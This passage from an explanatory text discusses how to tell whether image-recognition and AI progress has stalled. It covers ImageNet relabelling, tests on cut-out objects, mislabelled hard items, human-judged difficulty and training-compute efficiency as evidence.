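If progress on a task has really stopped, scores should stay flat after researchers correct the reference answers. On ImageNet, scores still improved. Among the 28,685 pictures whose old label is also the only valid new one, EfficientNet-L2 got 4.0% wrong and EVA-02 got 3.1% wrong, which is 23% fewer errors. But correction can also shrink apparent progress, as it did in *Are we done with ImageNet?*.

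Harder conditions can separate systems that score about the same on an ordinary test. Volkov and colleagues cut out 96,051 labelled objects and showed models only the cut-outs. Seven models that had scored between 88% and 91% on whole pictures now scored between 55% and 71%. EVA-02 fell from first place to sixth, slightly behind EfficientNet-L2. The models therefore differ in ways the usual score does not capture, but recognising an object without its surroundings is partly a different skill, and EVA-02's training on whole pictures had not prepared it for that.

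Choosing difficult items by whether models fail them also tends to select mislabelled ones. On one test built this way, *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. Measuring how hard each image is for people avoids selecting items by model failure. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), which describes such work at MIT, argues that progress towards human level is hard to judge objectively without a measure of difficulty.

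The computing power needed to reach a given score is a third kind of evidence. If a newer system reaches the same score with less computing power, its developers have found a better method even though the score is flat. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, although their estimates for individual model families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. The comparison works best well below a test's ceiling, because two systems with equal scores near the ceiling may differ in true accuracy. It also needs to cover a long period. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training computation, and a year at that pace would give an implausible 240-million-fold reduction.
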